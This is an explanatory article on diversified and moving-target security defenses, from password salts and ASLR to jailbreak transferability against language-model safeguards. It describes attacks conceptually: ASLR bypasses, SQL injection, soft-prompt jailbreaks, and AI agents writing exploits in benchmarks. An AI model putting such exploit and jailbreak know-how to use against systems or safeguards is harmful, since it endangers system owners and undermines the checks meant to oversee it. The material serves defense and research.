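# Diversified and Moving-Target Defenses Against Shareable Exploits and Jailbreaks

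## What is a shareable exploit, and how could varying the target stop it?

Diversified and moving-target defenses protect a computer system by making its details unpredictable to attackers. Diversification varies the system between copies or users. A moving-target defense changes it over time, or even between requests. An attack worked out on one copy should fail on the others, while legitimate users should notice no difference. Engineers have used such defenses in operating systems, pay television and online games, and researchers have more recently tried them on the safeguards that keep AI language models from helping with crime or weapons.

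A vulnerability is a weakness in a system, usually a mistake by whoever built or configured it. An exploit is an input or procedure that uses a weakness to make the system do what its defender forbids. Building a working exploit can take a skilled person months, but running it may take anyone only a few seconds. An exploit is transferable if it also works on other targets with little or no change, so anyone who obtains it can attack those targets without repeating the months of work. An exploit that works on one system will always transfer to exact copies of it, because they all have the same weakness in the same place.

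An early demonstration came on 2 November 1988, when a self-copying program called the Morris worm spread across the young internet. In *Diversity as a Defense Strategy in Information Systems*, Bain, Faatz and colleagues reconstruct how it spread. One of its methods sent too much text to a small network service, so that the excess overwrote the data that determined which code the service ran next. On VAX computers running one version of Unix, this gave the worm control. Sun's version of Unix had the same flaw but a slightly different memory layout, so the service only crashed, though the worm had other ways into Sun machines. Published estimates settled at 2,000 to 4,000 infected computers out of about 60,000.

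Bain and colleagues call their evidence that diversity protected the other 56,000 or more machines "anecdotal" at best, since the worm's author had written versions for only two kinds of machine, and his code had unused room for 17 more files. Accidental variety protects people only from an attacker who has not yet written a version for their machines.

### Making copies differ on purpose

Fred Cohen, known for early work on computer viruses, proposed generating this variety automatically in *Operating System Protection Through Program Evolution* (1993). He listed ways for a computer to turn one program into many equivalent versions, which produce the same outputs from the same inputs. These included replacing instructions with others that do the same job, reordering instructions, and inserting useless code. An attacker who beat one version might then be unable to reuse the attack on another.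 His aim, quoted in *Large-scale Automated Software Diversity* (Homescu, Jackson and colleagues, 2015), was to make an attack's cost "too high to be worth performing", even if the attack would eventually work.

Four years later, *Building Diverse Computer Systems* (Forrest, Somayaji and Ackley, 1997) presented what Homescu and colleagues consider the first practical implementation. Forrest and colleagues started from the observation that computers are far more alike than they need to be. A programming language fixes what a program must do but leaves many details open, such as where in memory each variable sits. Compilers, which translate source code into machine instructions, usually fill in those details the same way every time, and exploits come to depend on the result. The researchers' rule was therefore to "avoid unnecessary consistency" by choosing these details at random for each copy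 of a program.

To test this, Forrest and colleagues changed a standard compiler so that it added 8 to 64 bytes of random padding whenever a program reserved more than 16 bytes on its stack, the memory that holds a running function's working data. A known exploit against a Linux printing program relied on the exact distance between an input buffer and a nearby return address, and it failed on the padded version. Running time barely changed in the two programs they measured, and they estimated that padding increased stack use by 10 to 15%.

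This was a weak defense. Security researchers measure unpredictability in bits of entropy, where N bits means 2 to the power N equally likely possibilities. The padding came in steps of 8 bytes, and each buffer had eight possible paddings, or three bits of entropy, so a patient attacker could try them all. Forrest and colleagues also acknowledged that more entropy would not fix many holes, because those holes lie entirely within what the language permits a program to do and don't depend on the details being randomized.

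### The dispute over Microsoft

The idea reached a wider public in September 2003, when a group of security experts led by Dan Geer published a report calling Microsoft's dominance a danger to the internet. Geer made the case again in *Monoculture* (2003), a printed exchange with Dave Aucsmith. He was concerned about cascade failure, in which each computer that falls to an attack is then used to attack others. Cascades run fastest when all the machines are alike, because the attacking program has no decisions to make and only needs to find the next machine. Geer objected to sameness more than to Microsoft. He told an interviewer that an all-Linux monoculture "would be just as bad", as InternetNews' *Diversity Not the Answer to Monoculture Computing* reports. By then he had lost his job at a security firm that did business with Microsoft.

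Aucsmith replied that diversity costs money. Organizations standardize because it makes systems cheaper to buy, run and maintain, and a company with custom applications would have to redevelop them for each platform. He pointed out that airlines do not fly as many types of aircraft as possible in case one type has a design defect. The analyst Michael Gartenberg added in InternetNews that a company running two operating systems takes on the security problems of both. But RedMonk's *Monoculture or Mass Hysteria?* (2003), though itself skeptical, notes that the research firm Gartner was advising organizations to deploy some non-Windows systems as a defense.

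Two objections were more fundamental than cost. Cowan (2003), in *Heterogeneity as a form of obscurity, and its usefulness*, observed that beating two different systems takes an attacker about twice the effort of beating one, but running two also takes the defender about twice the effort, which would leave neither side better off. Scott Charney, Microsoft's security strategist, argued in a 2004 debate with Geer that operating systems would have to diversify "not into two but into millions", because the Slammer worm had measurably slowed the internet by infecting a tiny fraction of 1% of its machines (Fisher, 2004, *Security Experts Debate Danger of Computing Monoculture*).

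Schneier (2010), one of Geer's co-authors, came to agree with much of this. In *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture*, he wrote that computers running the same software still differ in their firewalls, antivirus programs and settings, which is partly why the Storm worm reached at most 10 million of more than a billion possible victims. He also thought that having two systems was little better than having one, and sometimes worse, because an attacker can choose the weaker one.

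The critics were right about buying a second operating system, but their objections do much less damage to Cohen's and Forrest's proposal. If a machine generates the variants, the defender does not pay twice for two, and "millions" becomes a reasonable specification. Microsoft moved in this direction in 2006, when it announced that Windows Vista would scramble some of its code's details. *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (Naraine, 2006) reports that Geer felt "total vindication". He claimed too much, because every copy was still Windows.

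Ken Birman and Fred Schneider (2008) reported on a workshop for the US Air Force in *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software*. They recommended one standard configuration, because experts can secure a single setup far better than thousands of administrators can each secure their own. They also recommended automated diversity against flaws in the software itself, where a monoculture makes matters worse. They warned that this protection is only probabilistic and often works by turning a break-in into a crash.

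### The password salt

The simplest working example is password storage, which is older than the debate. A well-run website stores a hash of each password instead of the password itself. A hash is a scrambled form that is easy to compute and very hard to reverse. An attacker who steals the file can still guess passwords by hashing every word in a dictionary and looking for matches. If every account uses the same hash function, the attacker can hash each word once and compare the result with all the accounts. The attacker can even prepare the table of hashed words before stealing anything, and give it to others.

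In *Password Security*, Morris and Thompson (1979) describe the remedy they built for Unix. When a user sets a password, the system appends a random number, called the salt, and hashes the two together. It stores the salt openly beside the hash so that it can repeat the calculation at the next login. Two people with the same password therefore almost always have different hashes, and a table of hashes computed with one salt is useless against passwords hashed with another.

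By their figures, one trial took 1.25 milliseconds on their computer with the hash function they first used. Without salts, trying a dictionary of 250,000 words therefore took about five minutes, whether the stolen file held one account or a million. If each of a million accounts had its own salt, the attacker would have to go through the dictionary a million times, which would take nearly ten years at the same speed. But the Unix salt had only 12 bits, or 4,096 possible values, so a million accounts would have to share them, and the search would take about fifteen days. Current US government rules, as Sakimura (2025) summarizes them, require at least 32 bits, or more than four billion values.

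LinkedIn did not salt its password hashes. Have I Been Pwned's *LinkedIn Data Breach* records that intruders took the hashes in 2012 and that the data went on sale in 2016. The security firm KoreLogic (2016) counted 177.5 million hashes in the list, of which only 61.8 million were distinct, so each successful guess revealed the password to nearly three accounts on average. KoreLogic had cracked 65% of the list by the time it published the count.

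A salt stops an attacker from reusing the same guessing work across many accounts, but as Morris and Thompson say, finding one particular password from scratch is exactly as hard as before. They saw that most of their work frustrated attackers who want as many passwords as possible from as many systems as possible.

### Secret keys and public methods

A salt works even though the thief can read it. Most diversified defenses ask for more, namely that the attacker not know which variant is running. Evans, Nguyen-Tuong and Knight, in *Effectiveness of Moving Target Defenses*, give the standard definition. Let S be a service with a vulnerability that the attacker knows about and the defender does not. The defender picks a secret key k at random from a set K and runs a transformed service, Sₖ, in place of S. The transformation has to meet two conditions:

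- For every legitimate input x, Sₖ(x) ≈ S(x): the user gets essentially the same answer as before.
- For every attack input a in some target class A, Sₖ(a) ≠ S(a): the input that would have compromised S does something harmless.

An attacker who learns k, or sometimes just part of it, can build a matching exploit. If the key has N bits of entropy and the attacker must guess all of it blind, each guess has a 1 in 2^N chance of succeeding. The defense holds only while every exploit the attacker has falls inside A and the attacker has not learned enough about k. A longer key helps with only the second condition.

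What matters is the entropy of the key, even if the results look more varied. Morris and Thompson describe a computer center that issued its users random eight-character passwords. Searching all such strings would have taken 112 years, but the generator had only 32,768 possible starting values. A friendly attacker tried them all and recovered every password in about a minute.

The definition doesn't specify how often the defender draws a new key. Each copy can keep the key it gets at installation, which stops an exploit from spreading between copies but lets an attacker study one copy for as long as they like. The defender can also draw a new key every hour or every day. Evans and colleagues describe an attack as taking time to probe the target, construct the exploit and launch it, so a new key partway through spoils the work. The key can even change with every request, so that an attacker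 can't rely on the next request reaching the variant they tested. Other designs need no secret. *N-Variant Systems* describes running two variants in parallel on the same input, with memory arranged so that no address is valid in both. An exploit that relies on a fixed address must fail in one of them, and a monitor detects the divergence.

In 1997, Forrest and colleagues responded to the objection that random variation is "security through obscurity", the discredited habit of relying on attackers not knowing how a system works. They agreed that secret algorithms deserve distrust, but argued that all security rests on some secret, such as a password or a private key, and that random variation generates more secrets of that kind. If a key leaks, only the copies that use it are exposed and their owner can quickly generate a new one, whereas a leaked method exposes every copy and the owner has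 to invent another. Morris and Thompson had published their password algorithm and invited attacks on it for much the same reason. A fair test of a varied defense therefore assumes an adaptive attacker, one who knows how the defense works, but not the key, and designs the attack specifically for it.

### Safeguards on language models

For a language model, a safeguard is any part of the deployed system that blocks misuse. Refusal training teaches the model to decline forbidden requests. An input classifier is a separate, usually smaller model that checks each request and can block it before the main model answers. An output classifier checks the answer as it is generated and can stop it. A probe is a small detector that looks for signs of forbidden content in the model's internal activity, the numbers it computes while producing an answer. Developers often combine several of these safeguards,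 and a jailbreak is an exploit that gets past them.

Schneier's point about hidden variety has less force here. Windows computers sat behind different firewalls with different settings, whereas a company that hosts a model may answer millions of people with the same model and the same classifiers. (It can also repair all of them at once, which Microsoft could not.)

A jailbreak is universal if one strategy gets a model past its safeguards on most forbidden questions in a domain, such as biological weapons. It is transferable if it also works on other targets, such as another company's model, another customer's deployment, or next month's version. A jailbreak can have either property without the other. One strategy might get a single model to answer nearly every forbidden chemistry question but fail on every other model, while a trick of wording might get ten models to answer one forbidden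 question but no others.

A defense can stop shareable exploits without stopping universal jailbreaks, and vice versa. If a company gives every customer's deployment its own variant of the safeguard, someone who breaks one deployment may have to start again on the next. But a universal jailbreak still works across the whole domain on the deployment it was built for, and someone who wants dangerous instructions needs only one such deployment. If the company instead installs a single, much better classifier everywhere, so that no strategy works on more than a question or two, it eliminates universal jailbreaks. Yet each small trick that remains works for every user of every copy, and people can pool these tricks.

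## How well has randomizing programs and memory worked?

Nearly all desktop and phone operating systems now place parts of each program at random positions in memory. This defense, address space layout randomization (ASLR), works against exploits that depend on known memory addresses.

A running program keeps its instructions, data and libraries (shared collections of ready-made functions) in memory, where every byte has a numbered address. When the program calls a function, it stores a return address on the stack so that the processor can resume at the right place afterwards. Suppose the function copies a user's input into a 64-byte buffer on the stack without checking the length. A long enough input runs past the end of the buffer and overwrites the return address. When the function finishes, the processor jumps to the address the attacker put there.

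At first, attackers sent their own instructions in the same input and pointed the return address at them. Operating systems were then changed so that a page of memory could be writable or executable, but not both. Attackers switched to using instructions already in memory. The standard C library, which every Unix program loads, contains a function named "system" that runs any command it receives, so the attacker only has to supply a command and the function's address. More elaborate exploits chain many short pieces of existing code, called gadgets, by listing their addresses on the stack.

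All of these exploits contain memory addresses that must be correct. Without randomization, the addresses are the same on every computer running the same version of the program, so an attacker can find them by examining their own copy. With ASLR, the operating system shifts a whole region of memory by a random offset chosen when the program starts or the computer boots. It adjusts the program's own references to match, so the program runs as before. The exploit's addresses are now wrong, so using them usually crashes the program.

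PaX, a project to harden Linux, published the first design for address space layout randomization (ASLR) in 2001. OpenBSD turned it on by default in 2003, and Linux followed in 2005. Microsoft announced it for Windows Vista in 2006.

### The attack on Apache

Shacham, Page and colleagues (2004), in *On the Effectiveness of Address-Space Randomization*, tested PaX on the 32-bit processors then in common use. Of the 32 bits in an address, the lowest 12 give a position within a page of memory, and PaX did not randomize the top four, to avoid breaking up the free space. That left 16 bits for randomizing the position of the libraries, or 65,536 possible positions.

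The researchers added a flaw to the Apache web server, modeled on a real one in an Oracle add-on, and attacked it from a second machine. Each attempt overflowed the buffer with a guess at the address of a function that makes a program pause. A wrong guess crashed the process handling the connection, and Apache started a replacement with the same memory layout. A right guess made the connection hang for 16 seconds. Because PaX moved the whole library as one block, that one address revealed all the others, and a second overflow ran the attacker's command. The search needed 32,768 guesses on average. Over ten trials, the attack took 216 seconds on average, with a range of 29 to 810. Re-randomizing the layout after every guess would only have doubled the expected number of guesses.

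The result angered Brad of grsecurity, a Linux-hardening project that hosted PaX's website. In a message reproduced in *Re* (Eren, 2004), a post to a security mailing list, he accused the researchers of setting up "optimum, unrealistic conditions". He said they seemed to have attacked over a local network, where connections are about a hundred times quicker than over the internet, and that their Apache accepted 150 connections at once. A quirk of Apache's stack also meant they didn't have to guess another 24 bits.

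The complaints about the network and the connections affect only the attack's speed. A hundredfold slowdown would turn 216 seconds into six hours, which is still practical against an unmonitored server. The extra 24 bits matter more, because other flaws may not let an attacker avoid finding the stack. By the researchers' count, an attacker who also had to find it would face 25 bits of randomness if the two searches could run one after the other, and 40 bits if they could not. At the speed of the Apache test, 25 bits would take more than a day and 40 bits more than a century.

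Brad's best point was that every wrong guess kills a process, and he thought a sensible monitor would react to fewer than five crashes. Shacham and colleagues had considered monitors and found no good way for them to react. A monitor that shuts the server down lets anyone knock the site offline, and they cited an estimate that Amazon lost about $180,000 for each hour of downtime. If the monitor acts only on ten crashes in a minute, the attacker can make nine guesses a minute and finish an average search in two and a half days. Brad asked whether an hour offline really costs more than 100,000 stolen card numbers. He added that PaX can save a copy of a program's memory at each crash, which an administrator could use to work out the secret flaw the attacker was using. He seems right about this, because randomization had turned a silent break-in into thousands of crashes, though that helps only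 a defender who reads the logs.

### One guess at many machines, or many guesses at one

How much protection 16 bits of randomization gives depends on the attacker's goal. Shmatikov notes in *Address Space Layout Randomization* that the Slammer worm of 2003 infected 75,000 database servers using the same code on every machine. If each server had had its own random 16-bit layout and the worm had made one blind guess at each, every guess would have had a 1 in 65,536 chance of succeeding. The worm could have expected to infect 75,000 ÷ 65,536, or about 1.1 machines, with roughly a one in three chance of infecting none.

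An attacker who targets one server and can keep trying gets in after 32,768 guesses on average, no matter how much the other 74,999 servers differ from one another.

A worm could also carry the guessing routine. If each infected machine took 216 seconds to infect another, and could always find one that was vulnerable, the number infected would double every 216 seconds and pass 75,000 in about an hour. Shacham and colleagues concluded that on 32-bit machines the only benefit of this kind of randomization was to slow worms down a little. That understates its value for targets that allow only one or two tries, such as a browser whose user may not reopen the page that crashed it. But 16 bits were clearly too few for servers that restart themselves. The researchers recommended moving to 64-bit processors, which they expected to leave at least 40 bits for randomization.

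### Varying the program itself

ASLR moves large blocks of memory but leaves everything inside a block in the same order. Cohen and Forrest had wanted to vary the programs themselves. In *SoK* (2014), Larsen, Homescu and colleagues surveyed two decades of attempts to do so. Besides making the instruction changes Cohen listed, a compiler can store values in different registers (the processor's small built-in storage slots), shuffle whole functions and rearrange the data on the stack.

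A vendor can make these changes while compiling the program, or a tool on the user's computer can make them when the user installs or starts it. In the studies Larsen and colleagues collected, changes made during compilation generally slowed programs by 1 to 11%, while changes made on the user's computer slowed them by about 1% to 250%. Tools on the user's computer usually have only the finished program to work from, so they cannot always distinguish instructions from data, and many add checks to catch their own mistakes.

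One compiler kept the slowdown to 1% by measuring which parts of a program run most often and changing those parts less. ASLR slowed programs by about 9% on 32-bit machines and 2% on 64-bit ones. Larsen and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that a defense must slow programs by less than 5 to 10% to be widely adopted.

Several compiler methods met that standard, yet in 2014 ASLR was the only randomizing defense of this family in wide use, so speed was evidently not the only obstacle. A vendor that ships a different program to each customer has to build and store every copy, although reusing repeated work can cut compilation time by up to 92%. Crash reports from two customers with the same bug no longer match, and each copy may need its own patch. If a tool rewrites the program after installation, the vendor's digital signature no longer matches the file. ASLR avoids these problems because every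 customer has the same file on disk and the differences exist only in memory.

Compilers can also vary successive releases of a program. Attackers compare the versions before and after an update to find the flaw it repairs, then attack people who haven't updated. Random changes throughout the new version make the repair harder to find. Larsen and colleagues list a slowdown of 5 to 30% for one such method.

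Instruction-set randomization in effect gives each running program its own machine language. In the simplest version, the system combines every byte of the program with a secret key and reverses the operation just before the processor executes it. Instructions that an attacker injects were never combined with the key, so decoding turns them into nonsense. Ordinary processors do not decode programs this way, so the early systems had to emulate a processor in software. One slowed Apache by 62%. Another slowed a file-transfer program by 33%, a mail server by 1,974% and a program computing Fibonacci numbers by 28,781%, though Larsen and colleagues treat that system as an outlier. A later design reduced the slowdown to 17%.

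Instruction-set randomization would have added little protection even with no overhead. Shacham and colleagues point out that it does not stop an attacker from jumping to code already in memory, because the system decodes that code correctly. And the rule that memory can be writable or executable, but not both, already stops most injected code with almost no overhead.

Larsen and colleagues also warn that entropy can overstate how much protection any of these methods give. Two variants may differ in thousands of places and still have the same useful gadget at the same address. Some researchers therefore count the gadgets that survive from one variant to the next, which is closer to what an attacker cares about.

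### Getting around the randomness

Attackers rarely have to search the whole space as Shacham and colleagues did. Sometimes part of the program stays at a fixed address. In Windows Vista, according to Shmatikov, any library could opt out of ASLR, and the software that runs Java programs did not use it. One fixed block of code can supply enough gadgets for an exploit, even if the system randomizes everything else.

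In other cases the attacker can make many guesses correct at once. A web page could use a Java program to fill nearly 100 megabytes of the browser's memory with copies of the attack code. The block's starting address was random only within a range of about 80 megabytes, so some addresses fell inside the attacker's data wherever the block began. The exploit could jump to one of those addresses every time without guessing, even though the layout kept all its nominal entropy.

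The most damaging problem is an information leak, any flaw or side effect that reveals part of a program's memory. Under ordinary ASLR, the distance between two functions in a library never changes, so an attacker who learns where one is can find the other by addition. A single leaked address therefore tells the attacker as much as a successful search would, without causing any crashes. Leaks can also be indirect. Larsen and colleagues describe an attack on the nginx web server in which the attacker located gadgets, even in fully diversified copies, just by observing which inputs crashed it.

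Researchers designed finer-grained randomization partly to survive leaks. If every function moves independently, one leaked address reveals the location of only one function. Snow, Monrose and colleagues showed in *Just-In-Time Code Reuse* (2013) that this protection fails when the attacker can use the same leak repeatedly. They assumed a defense stronger than any in commercial use. It shuffled functions and smaller blocks, moved individual instructions, and repeated this each time the program started.

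Their exploit ran as a script on a web page. It started from one known code address and read the page of memory around it. The script then followed calls and jumps in that code to other pages and read those too, until it had enough, often hundreds of pages. It searched them for gadgets and for the operating-system functions it needed. It then compiled the attacker's program into a list of the addresses it had just found, and only then took control.

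The whole attack took 22.5 seconds against Internet Explorer 8. For Internet Explorer 10, the researchers had no public exploit to build on, so they wrote a plugin with deliberate flaws. The attack through that plugin took 15.4 seconds with a slow leak and 2.3 seconds with a fast one. They also tried their gadget search on 52 Windows libraries that a randomizing tool had rewritten. The search found slightly more gadgets than in the originals, because the rewriting had accidentally created new ones.

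Diversification was meant to make attackers repeat their work for every copy of a program. Snow and colleagues automated that work with an exploit that adapts itself to each victim in seconds, so the same exploit works even when no two victims have the same memory layout. The attack still requires a flaw that lets it read memory on demand, and somewhere to run its script. Moving the code again before the script finishes would defeat it, but one earlier design for operating-system kernels slowed the machine by more than 10% when it moved the code every five seconds, and by nearly 50% when it did so every second.

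### ASLR on current systems

Most computers now have 64-bit processors, but their operating systems provide much less than the 40 bits of randomness that Shacham and colleagues expected. *The Illusion of Randomness* (2024) reports measurements of where Windows 11, macOS Ventura and Ubuntu Linux put things in memory across many program runs and restarts. The figures here come from a thesis summary of the same title, which compares them with 20 bits, a common threshold for sufficient randomness. Linux did well, with about 27 bits for all executable code. Windows 11 moved executable code only when the computer restarted, and then gave libraries about 13 bits. Across restarts, macOS gave them about 12 bits and Android 13 gave them about 10.

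Thirteen bits give 8,192 possible positions. At the speed of the Apache test, an attacker would need about 27 seconds on average to find the right one, provided the target kept restarting with the same layout. Because Windows keeps libraries in the same positions until the computer restarts, an attacker who can already run a program on the machine can find them without guessing.

Linux's randomization also weakened when version 5.18, released in 2022, began placing large files at 2-megabyte boundaries instead of 4-kilobyte ones to improve performance. The standard C library was by then large enough for this rule to apply, so the entropy of its address fell from 28 bits to 19. At the speed of the Apache test, an attacker would have needed half an hour on average to find the address, instead of ten days. Ubuntu has since raised its randomization setting to compensate.

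The kernel, the core of the operating system, has fewer possible positions. According to *Oreo* (2024), Linux chooses among only 512 positions for its kernel code, or 9 bits of entropy. Guessing is risky for an attacker because a wrong jump can crash the whole machine, but programs on the same computer can often infer the position from hardware side effects, such as how long certain operations take. *Oreo* finds that such an attack leaves zero entropy and that a larger range of positions would not help. In 2025 work cited by *The Predictable Unpredictable* (Ingram, 2026), Brizendine and Rimal located Windows system libraries through predictable internal structures.

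### Exploits written by AI

Until recently, getting past ASLR took an expert. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents could do it, using 898 known flaws in ordinary programs, in V8 (the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript) and in the Linux kernel. For each flaw, an agent received the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggered it, and had two hours to write an exploit that ran unauthorized code. The researchers first ran the tasks with the standard defenses off, then reran the ones the agents had solved with the defenses on.

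| Working exploits, defenses off → on | Ordinary programs | V8 | Linux kernel | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | 107 → 25 | 38 → 17 | 12 → 3 | 157 → 45 |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 71 → 10 | 27 → 3 | 22 → 8 | 120 → 21 |
| GPT-5.4 (OpenAI) | 38 → 2 | 15 → 0 | 1 → 1 | 54 → 3 |

The other four models no longer succeeded at all once the defenses were on. ASLR was only partly responsible, because the researchers turned on other defenses with it, such as a sandbox that confines V8's memory. In one V8 exploit they examined closely, ASLR kept GPT-5.4 from working out the addresses it needed, and the sandboxes blocked later steps. The setup also favored a patient attacker, since agents could probe the target repeatedly and ask for a reset.

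The successful agents used methods that human attackers had already developed. Some overwrote only the lowest part of an address, which ASLR leaves mostly unchanged, and guessed the few random bits that remained. Others used side channels. With the defenses off, GPT-5.5's successful runs cost an average of $23 each.

Anthropic's researchers report similar abilities. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) write that the model took full control of Linux machines with exploits that included ways around the kernel's randomization. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s new AI model finds and exploits zero-days across every major OS* reports that the model picked 40 promising kernel flaws from a list of 100 and built such exploits for more than half of them.

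ExploitBench, a set of 41 V8 flaws, is the most direct test of whether such exploits transfer. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) used it to evaluate several models in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*. At the higher levels, the benchmark replays each exploit on several random memory layouts, so an exploit with a leaked address written into it fails. Mythos Preview achieved full code execution on 21 of the 41 flaws. Like Snow and colleagues' script, these exploits have to find their addresses afresh on every copy, but here the model wrote the code that finds them. In May 2026 Cheng and colleagues expected models of this strength to be widely available within six to twelve months. ASLR still forces attackers to find a leak or another way around the randomness, but they no longer need to be specialists to do so.

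## Why does diversity stop some exploits and not others?

ASLR hides memory addresses, so it can stop only exploits that need them, and many do not. A defender who varies a program has to keep everything its legitimate users rely on unchanged, because a variant that breaks their work is useless. An exploit that depends only on what the defender has kept unchanged will therefore work on every variant.

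Diversity can stop implementation-level exploits because they depend on details, such as memory addresses, that the defender can change without changing the system's purpose. It doesn't stop semantic exploits, which depend on the system's meaning or intended function, because every useful variant shares these. Using a longer key to randomize the variants therefore helps only against implementation-level exploits.

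Buffer overflows are implementation-level because C doesn't define what happens when a program writes past the end of a buffer. A correct run of the program never does that, so a compiler can rearrange whatever lies beyond the buffer without affecting legitimate users. A tool can therefore diversify programs automatically, as Evans and colleagues point out. The tool needs no description of what a program is for, only the assumption that the program doesn't depend on behavior the language leaves undefined.

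Varying a program's higher-level behavior requires understanding the application well enough to know what its users can do without. Evans and colleagues say that this usually takes manual work, and that the security of the resulting variants is much harder to assess. Manual work also produces too few variants for a moving-target defense, which needs many.

### Exploits that ignore the memory layout

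Many websites keep their data in a database and query it in a language called SQL. A login page might insert the name and password a visitor types into a prepared command that looks up the matching account. If the site doesn't check the input, an attacker can type SQL instead of a name. This attack is called SQL injection. In an example from Boyd and Keromytis's *SQLrand*, the inserted text adds a condition that is always true and turns the rest of the command, including the password check, into a comment. The database then returns an account, and the site lets the attacker in.

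SQL injection does not depend on where anything sits in memory. The website inserts the attacker's text into a query as its programmers intended, and the database interprets the resulting SQL correctly. Evans and colleagues note that randomizing the server's memory layout and instruction set does not prevent the attack.

Attackers can also corrupt a program's memory without redirecting the program to other code. *Non-Control-Data Attacks Are Realistic Threats* (Chen, Xu et al., 2005) demonstrated this on WU-FTPD, then one of the most widely used file servers, which had a flaw that let a logged-in user overwrite a chosen location in memory. The exploits in circulation overwrote return addresses or similar values to make the server run the attacker's code. The paper's attack instead overwrote the number that recorded which user had logged in.

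The server briefly took on administrator rights for certain network operations, then returned to the rights of the recorded user. On Unix, the administrator is user number 0, so once the researchers had changed the recorded number to 0, the server kept administrator rights after such an operation. They could then download the machine's password file, add an administrator account and upload the file again, without the server ever running any instructions but its own.

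Chen and colleagues also attacked web, Telnet and SSH servers. Their targets included configuration settings, input that had already passed a security check, and the value recording whether a login had succeeded. Each attack did as much damage as the usual exploit of the same flaw. The researchers suspected that attackers rarely used this method because the usual exploits were easier to write and required less knowledge of the application. Twenty years later, in *Non-control-Data Attacks and Defenses*, Chong (2025) still considers the threat inadequately addressed.

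These attacks are only partly semantic. User 0 is the administrator on every Unix machine, but the location of the stored user number can vary, and an attacker who needs its exact address still has to get past ASLR. Often the attacker doesn't need the address. Evans and colleagues describe cases where the overflowing buffer and the target value belong to the same data structure. Ordinary ASLR moves the structure as a whole, so the distance between them is the same in every copy. Finer randomization could change that distance, but it would require a deeper analysis of the program. An exploit can depend on several things at once, and a defender needs to vary only one of them to stop it.

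### Random tags on database commands

Boyd and Keromytis found a way to randomize SQL. Their tool appends a secret number to every SQL keyword in a website's prepared commands, so that with the key 123, "select" becomes "select123". A small program called a proxy sits between the website and the database. It recognizes only keywords with the right number, removes the numbers and passes the ordinary SQL to the database. If an attacker types "or" into a login form, the word has no number, so the proxy doesn't recognize it as a keyword and rejects the whole command as invalid.

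The researchers tested this on two web applications with known flaws. In phpBB, a bulletin board, an attacker could extract a user's password one byte at a time, and in PHP-Nuke, a content manager, several modules were open to injection. The proxy stopped the attacks they tried on both. It added 0.2 to 0.3 milliseconds to a query on average and 6.5 milliseconds at worst. But phpBB displayed the SQL command, including the secret number, whenever a search found nothing, so an attacker who saw it could have written valid commands.

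Randomization stopped SQL injection, even though it had looked like a semantic exploit. This worked because website users type names, passwords and search terms, never SQL. Only the site's own commands and the proxy have to use the same keywords, so the defender can change them, much like memory addresses. Whether an exploit counts as semantic depends on which parties have to share the feature it uses.

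The tags protect only that vocabulary. Suppose a site lets customers view an invoice by number but doesn't check whose invoice it is. An attacker can enter someone else's invoice number, and because the number contains no SQL, the proxy will pass the request through like any other.

### Attacks on a model's input and on its internals

People use language models by writing ordinary language, and jailbreaks usually arrive the same way, so a defender has no private vocabulary between the user and the model to scramble. But the model's internals are entirely private. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, worked out what difference it makes to an attack when two models do the same thing with different internals.

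The proof concerns a simplified network with two stages. The first stage turns an input x into a list of H numbers, φ(x), called its representation. The second stage multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. If w is the list of weights, the output is f(x) = w · φ(x).

They then construct a second network using an invertible matrix Q, which mixes the H numbers in a way that can be undone. The second network has the representation Q⁻¹φ(x) and the weights Qᵀw. The two changes cancel out, so its output is w · QQ⁻¹φ(x) = w · φ(x), the same as the first network's for every possible input. Q works like a secret key. An attacker can now try two things:

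- **Change the input**, from x to x + δ. The networks agree on every input, including this one, so the attack does exactly the same thing to both, whatever Q is.
- **Change the representation**, by adding d to it directly. This changes the first network's output by w · d and the second network's by w · Qd, which is usually a different amount.

Suppose two networks each represent an input with two numbers. The first network bases its output on the first number alone. The second stores the same information in its second number and uses only that. An attacker who has learned to raise the first number can control the first network's output but has no effect on the second's.

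To find out how much of an internal attack usually carries over, Gupta and colleagues let Q be a random rotation, possibly combined with a reflection. They gave the attacker the best change of a fixed size against the first network, which is one in the direction of w. The fraction of its effect that the second network suffers is then

R = (w · Qw) / |w|² = cos θ,

where θ is the angle between w and Qw. In a space with many dimensions, two random directions are almost always nearly perpendicular, so the cosine is close to zero. It is negative half the time, which means the attack pushes the second network the wrong way. Its average size, ignoring the sign, is about √(2/πH). For a representation of 4,096 numbers, a common size in language models, that is about 1.2%. By their bound, the chance that even a tenth of the effect carries over is less than three in a billion.

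The half of the proof about inputs is true by construction, because two networks that respond identically to every input must also respond identically to every attack. Real variants have to match only on legitimate requests, and a defender hopes they will differ on jailbreaks. The proof therefore shows that rearranging a model's internals without changing its behavior can't stop any text jailbreak. This kind of diversification would stop attacks that write directly into the internals, but people who use a model through a company's website can't do that.

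### Tests on real models

Gupta and colleagues tested the idea on ten image classifiers that differed only in the random numbers used to start their training. They looked for a single pattern of noise that would make the classifiers mistake one kind of object for another. Noise added to the images worked about as well on new classifiers as on the ones they had attacked. Noise added to an internal layer rarely transferred, though it sometimes did at the first layer, where the networks probably did not yet differ much.

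For language models, they used soft prompts, which are sequences of vectors that an attacker feeds into the model in place of words and that need not correspond to any text. They optimized soft prompts against eight models and tried each prompt on other models with representations of the same size. The prompts often jailbroke the model they were made for but almost never the others. The optimization was unstable, which the researchers say limits what they can conclude about language models.

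Images given to a language model fall on the internal side of this divide. Many vision-language models, which accept both images and text, have a connecting part that translates the output of an image-processing network into the language model's representations. Each model learns its own translation. Two earlier studies found that image jailbreaks hardly ever transferred between such models, even when researchers optimized an image against eight models at once. Gupta and colleagues optimized text jailbreaks against two vision-language models at a time and tested them on 14 others. Success rates ranged from 0 to 100% and tended to be higher when the models shared an underlying language model.

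A 2026 version of the work, *Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities*, suggests that such mismatched internal connections are a natural defense against transfer. These mismatches are the closest thing in a language model to Boyd and Keromytis's tags. Users need the model to recognize what is in a photograph, but they don't care which internal numbers represent it. The mismatches protect only against attacks that depend on those numbers, so they would not stop a photograph of a written jailbreak that the model can read.

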